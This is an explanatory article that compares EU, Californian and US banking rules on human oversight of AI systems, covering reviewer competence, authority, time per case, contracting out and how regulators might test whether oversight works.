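In that example, the hiring manager can do everything except stop the scoring module, but the technician and the compliance officer can stop it. This arrangement is probably lawful. The provider has to enable these abilities only as far as is appropriate and proportionate, so several people can presumably share them.

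The article requires the provider to enable overseers to stay aware of automation bias, but awareness doesn't guarantee that they will resist it. A warning on the screen might satisfy the article and still leave overseers just as likely to accept a wrong suggestion.

An extra rule applies to systems that identify people from their faces or other biometric data. A deployer may not act on a match until at least two people have "separately verified and confirmed" it, according to the text reproduced by DATUREX, a German data protection firm. Both must have the necessary competence, training and authority. If each person wrongly confirms one false match in ten, two people working independently will let through one in 100, but the rate stays at one in ten if the second person simply trusts the first.

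The two-person rule doesn't apply to policing, migration, border control or asylum where EU or national law considers it disproportionate. A false match in those settings could lead to an arrest or a deportation, so the exception removes the second check for some of the people who need it most.

### Whom the deployer has to appoint

Article 26 requires the organisation that uses the system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to support them. The organisation must also monitor the system according to the provider's instructions. If the system appears to present a serious risk, the organisation must suspend its use and inform the provider.

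The article requires "natural persons", meaning human beings, but doesn't specify who must employ them. It also leaves deployers free to organise their own resources. A hospital could therefore pay an outside radiology firm to check an AI system's findings at night, but the contract would have to give the firm's radiologists the power to overrule the software. A reviewer who could only add a comment to a spreadsheet wouldn't meet the requirement, whether they worked for a vendor or the hospital.

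In practice, the text may still favour employees a little, because their authority is easier to prove. A hospital can show that its head of radiology has authority over how her department uses a tool. It would have more trouble showing this for a contractor in another country who doesn't know whom to call, though a well-written contract could provide the proof.

The deployer keeps its duty under Article 26 whoever does the overseeing, even if a vendor agrees to cover its losses. National authorities can fine a large company that breaches this duty up to €15 million or 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. Andrews notes that if the technology causes harm, it will also matter how closely the overseer followed the provider's instructions. A deployer therefore needs records of what its overseers knew and did.

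The Act doesn't define "competence" or "support" in numbers. It sets no minimum reading time and no qualification for any particular job. Authorities could reasonably decide that a reviewer with 15 seconds for each case lacks support, but they haven't had the chance to decide anything yet.

### When the developer doesn't know enough either

Article 26 works only if deployers understand their systems, and they depend on developers for that understanding. Punzi and colleagues examined this problem with the Italian bank Intesa Sanpaolo, using a hypothetical hiring system built on another company's large language model.

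The software reads each CV, converts it into numbers, compares those numbers with the job description and produces a shortlist, from which a recruiter makes the final choice. The company that assembles this product is the provider of the high-risk system and must make sure the system complies with the Act. The company may not know how the language model inside works, because the model's developer can keep much of that information secret. The recruiter then knows even less. Punzi and colleagues conclude that deployers may struggle to oversee such a system meaningfully.

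Another difficulty is that the recruiter reviews applicants only after the software has screened them. Suppose 1,000 people apply and the software shortlists 50. She can reject a weak candidate among the 50, but she never sees a strong candidate ranked 300th. A rule that puts a competent person in charge of the final decision doesn't help that candidate unless she also checks a sample of the other 950.

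### Monitoring after sale

Article 72 of the EU AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to keep monitoring them after sale. Providers must have a plan for collecting and analysing data, including data from deployers, on how each system performs throughout its life, and must check that it still complies with the Act.

This is the closest European law comes to requiring developers to maintain systemic oversight. For example, the provider of a sepsis alert could ask every hospital for a weekly count of alerts and a sample of checked cases, and warn hospitals without their own analyst when the figures change.

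Article 72 has no equivalent of Article 26's list of competence, training, authority and support. It requires the provider to have a monitoring system but doesn't specify who should read the results or whether that person can change the model. The provider could hire a vendor to read all the results, though it would remain responsible for the monitoring. The law gives the provider more freedom over whom it appoints than it gives the hospital that bought the product.

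### How an authority could test oversight

An authority can easily check whether a company has named an overseer, but it is much harder to check whether the overseer is any good. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) points out that there is no settled standard for judging whether oversight is effective, whether overseers recognise automation bias, or whether they understand a system's limits well enough.

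Gaube and colleagues propose judging oversight by whether it makes harm less likely and less severe. They describe three increasingly demanding ways to do this. In handover, a person takes control when the system fails or reaches the limits of its competence. In error detection, the person identifies bad outputs and decides whether to override them. In synergy, the person overrides the bad outputs and trusts the good ones, so that the person and the system together can do better than either alone.

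The Act requires "effective" oversight without specifying what counts as effective, and the choice of standard could decide whether a hospital complies. Suppose software alone misreads 5 scans in 100, a doctor alone misreads 8, and the doctor using the software misreads 6. She catches some of the software's errors, so she meets a simple test of error detection. But she also overrules the software when it is right, and patients would have been better off with the software alone.

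The Omnibus text in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *AI Act Documents* requires the Commission to publish practical examples of how to comply with the Act's AI literacy rule, which concerns general knowledge of AI. It also requires a board of national representatives to adopt recommendations. The examples may help a hospital plan a training course, but they won't show whether its doctors catch mistakes afterwards.

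### California's definition of human involvement

California doesn't require businesses to appoint overseers. Its privacy regulations give people rights when a business uses automated technology to make a significant decision about them, such as whether to offer a job or a loan. These rights include notice and, in some cases, an appeal. The rules apply only if the technology replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making, meaning the business uses the output "without human involvement". Faegre Drinker's *CPPA Approves Regulations on Automated Decisionmaking Technology, Risk Assessments, Cybersecurity Audits* sets out the definitions.

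For human involvement to count, the reviewer must meet three conditions:

- know how to interpret the technology's output and use it to make the decision
- review and analyse the output, along with any other relevant information
- have the authority to make or change the decision on the basis of that analysis

The state has given the regulations final approval, according to Manatt's *California Finalizes Rules on Automated Decisionmaking, Risk Assessments & Cybersecurity Audits*, and businesses have until 1 January 2027 to comply with this part. The definition concerns what the reviewer knows and does, so a vendor's reviewer can qualify. She needs to understand the software's output but doesn't need a professional qualification. If her involvement is inadequate, the business that makes the decision still has to comply with the regulations.

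This definition requires more than having a person somewhere in the process. A clerk who signs off every rejection without reading it fails the second condition, and a reviewer who has to ask a manager before changing a result fails the third.

But a business that meets all three conditions avoids the rules on automated decisions, so it has a reason to claim human involvement as cheaply as possible. Suppose software recommends rejecting 4,800 job applicants. If reviewers spend five minutes on each, the work takes 400 hours and costs $6,000 at Outlier's top rate for generalists. At 30 seconds each, it takes 40 hours and costs $600. The definition sets no minimum time, so the state's privacy agency would have to argue that nobody can review and analyse an application in 30 seconds.

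Consumer Watchdog, a campaign group, says the rules are too narrow. An earlier draft also covered technology that would "facilitate" human decisions. The group says that removing this word appears to let people opt out only when technology fully replaces human judgement. This slightly overstates the change, because the final text also covers technology that substantially replaces human decisions. But the concern still holds in practice, because software can strongly influence a reviewer who meets all three conditions, as the mammogram experiment showed.

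### Banks and effective challenge

Banks have used statistical models for decades to grant credit and detect fraud, and American supervisors have published guidance on checking them. The best-known version, SR 11-7, dates from 2011. On 17 April 2026, the Federal Reserve, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation replaced it with *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), which the OCC issued to its own banks as Bulletin 2026-13.

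The guidance centres on "effective challenge", in which experts analyse a model critically and get it changed where necessary, from development through daily use. They need enough expertise to judge the model, enough independence to stay objective, and the "organizational standing and influence to effect any change". The OpenAI testers who felt uneasy about GPT-4o had the expertise but not the standing, so they didn't provide effective challenge under this definition.

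Independence matters more in the bank guidance than in the AI Act, whose Article 26 doesn't mention it. A bank employee can be independent if she doesn't report to the people who built the model. The guidance says a bank should manage conflicts between development and validation teams. It also says that a validation's quality depends on its rigour, not on where the validators sit in the organisation, which allows for both in-house and outside reviewers.

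A bank that uses outside help should supervise it and include it in its own risk management. If the bank buys a model, either its own staff or outsiders can validate it, even when the seller won't reveal the code. Internal auditors check whether the whole process works, without repeating the validation, much as in the three lines model.

Two limits weaken the guidance. First, supervisors won't criticise a bank merely for failing to follow it, although they can still act if poor management of a model leads to a violation of law or an unsafe practice. Second, the guidance covers conventional credit-scoring models but excludes generative AI, such as a chatbot that tells customers about their overdraft fees, and agentic AI, meaning systems that take actions themselves. The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026) explains that both are new and changing fast, and announces plans to ask for information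 about banks' use of them.

### The OCC's framework for chatbots and agents

The OCC began to fill this gap on 4 November 2026 with a framework for bank examiners. The framework calls AI "Super Intelligence", the term the federal government now prefers. According to the National Law Review's *OCC Issues AI Supervisory Framework for Generative and Agentic Systems*, a reviewer may need the expertise, information, capacity and authority to reject, change, pause or halt an action.

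"Capacity" includes whether the reviewer has enough time, which the April guidance largely leaves out. According to the framework, high-volume approvals can undermine oversight. A bank employee who approves 600 payments in an eight-hour day has 48 seconds for each, including any time spent looking up the customer.

The framework sorts AI uses into four illustrative tiers, which Crowell & Moring's *OCC’s AI Examiner Framework* (2026) summarises.

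| Tier | Typical features | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Critical | Acts at least partly by itself, with serious effects that are hard to reverse | Making payments; releasing a hold on suspected fraud |
| High | Acts, or weighs heavily in a decision, while a person monitors it | AI-assisted lending decisions; messages an agent sends to customers |
| Moderate | Supports a decision that a person must approve | Summarising documents for a credit memo |
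| Low | Takes no action and sees no customer or financial data | Answering employees' general questions |

A bank can move a system towards a lower tier by having a person approve its outputs. As in California, this gives the bank a reason to exaggerate how much that person does. The framework warns against reducing a human role to "a nominal click", and Crowell & Moring advise banks to keep records of approvals and interventions as evidence.

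Those records can be ambiguous. If an employee approved all 10,000 payments an agent proposed last month, she may have stopped reading them, or the agent may have made no mistakes. The bank could check whether she is reading them by adding 50 payments that she should reject.

A bank that outsources generally remains accountable for managing the risks, even when it buys software from one company that contains a model from another with which it has no contract. Steptoe's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework For AI And Autonomous Agents In Banking* (2026) adds that naming a reviewer may not amount to meaningful oversight, and that the bank may also need to be able to suspend autonomous systems promptly and restrict their permissions.

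Like the April guidance, the framework creates no new duties. Since 2 November, the OCC's examiners can issue a matter requiring attention, a formal demand for correction, only for an actual violation of law or an imprudent practice that meets set criteria for financial risk. A reviewer's approving decisions without reading them wouldn't be enough on its own to justify one. If she approved a payment or lending decision that broke the law, the bank would be responsible under rules that long predate the framework.

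Examiners can still put pressure on banks by asking questions. In June they were asking about human oversight, vendors, subcontractors and kill switches, according to CNA's *US bank regulators ramp up scrutiny of AI use at financial companies*. By October they were asking whether people remained involved in key decisions and how a bank could shut down an autonomous system, people familiar with the inquiries told Reuters (*Banking watchdogs ramp up AI scrutiny as stability fears mount, sources say*, Khaleej Times, 2026). A bank that expects these questions has a reason to prepare good answers, even if it can't be punished for following its own methods.

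### Promises and proposals for outside checks

The White House accord of September 2026 is voluntary, so a company that broke its pledge to work with an independent auditor or evaluator would risk its reputation but not a fine. No law requires Anthropic or OpenAI to keep their embedded evaluators either.

Two bills introduced in California in 2025 took different approaches to putting outside checks into law. The first draft of one, SB 813, would have the state's attorney general approve private bodies to certify AI models. A developer with a certified model would gain a defence against some lawsuits over injuries or damage. That defence would give developers a strong reason to accept outside checks, but also a reason to look for the most lenient certifier. Under the European and banking rules, by contrast, a company that brings in outsiders stays just as accountable as before.

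AB 1405, as first drafted, would require auditors to register with a state agency and let members of the public report auditors' misconduct. That would address a weakness of voluntary audits, in which the developer chooses its auditor and outsiders can't easily tell whether the auditor is competent. Neither draft was mainly about the people who read daily conversations. Senator Markey's promised bill on remote operators would come closer, because it would set standards for the workers' qualifications.

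### Whether people can do what the rules assign to them

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green, who studies how governments use algorithms, surveyed 41 such policies and argued that people are mostly unable to do what the policies require. Worse, an agency can use the presence of a human reviewer to justify a faulty algorithm that it shouldn't have adopted. When something goes wrong, the blame may fall on the reviewer instead of on the agency or the company that sold the software.

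Gaube and colleagues, citing Green, acknowledge that oversight may sometimes not be humanly possible. They are most concerned about arrangements that make people responsible for preventing harm without giving them the means to do so, because these create an illusion of control.

Defenders of the newer rules can reply that these rules now require more than a person in the process. Article 26 requires competence, training, authority and support, California requires the power to change the decision, and the bank guidance calls for standing in the organisation. This answers part of Green's argument well. A reviewer with real authority and enough time is much less likely to serve as a scapegoat, and a bad algorithm might no longer save money for an agency that had to provide both.

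The reply is weaker on competence. The very experienced radiologists in the mammogram experiment were competent by any ordinary standard and free to choose their own ratings, yet they rated most cases incorrectly when the suggested rating was wrong. Johannes Walter, a researcher at the ZEW economic research institute in Germany, told Andrews that judges have extensive training in their own work but there is little research on how to improve their judgement of AI advice. A court could appoint its best judge to oversee a sentencing tool and still not know whether she would notice its errors.

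Before an agency uses an algorithm, Green would require it to justify that use and provide evidence that people can oversee the algorithm in the way proposed. The public could then review both. None of the European, Californian or banking rules goes that far. An authority could move in this direction by treating test results as evidence of competence under Article 26.

Suppose a hospital wants to use software that misreads 2 per cent of scans, and its radiologists catch 45 per cent of the errors planted to test them. Over 10,000 scans, the software would make 200 mistakes and the radiologists would miss about 110. The hospital and the authority could then discuss whether 110 is acceptable, which is more useful than discussing whether the radiologists have the right certificates. If it isn't acceptable and better training doesn't help, the hospital shouldn't use the software for that purpose.

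### The rules compared

| Rule and status | Who must oversee | What they must know | What they must be able to do | May the work be contracted out? | Who stays responsible |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU Articles 14 and 26; binding from December 2027 or August 2028 | People the deployer appoints, using a system the provider has made fit for oversight | The system's capacities and limits, how to read its output, and the risk of automation bias | Override the output and intervene in or stop the system | Yes, if the contractor's staff have the competence, training, authority and support | The provider for the design; the deployer for the overseers |
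| EU Article 72; same dates | The provider, through whomever it chooses | Not specified | Collect and analyse data on performance | Yes | The provider |
| California privacy regulations; businesses must comply by January 2027 | Nobody, but a qualifying reviewer takes the decision outside the rules | How to interpret and use the output | Analyse the case and change the decision | Yes; the definition doesn't mention employment | The business that makes the decision |
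| Bank guidance of April 2026; not enforceable; excludes generative and agentic AI | Objective experts | Enough about models to challenge them | Get the model changed | Yes, under the bank's supervision | The bank |
| OCC framework of November 2026; creates no new duties | Reviewers suited to the risk of each use | Enough to judge the action, with the information to do so | Reject, change, pause or halt it in the time available | Yes | The bank |
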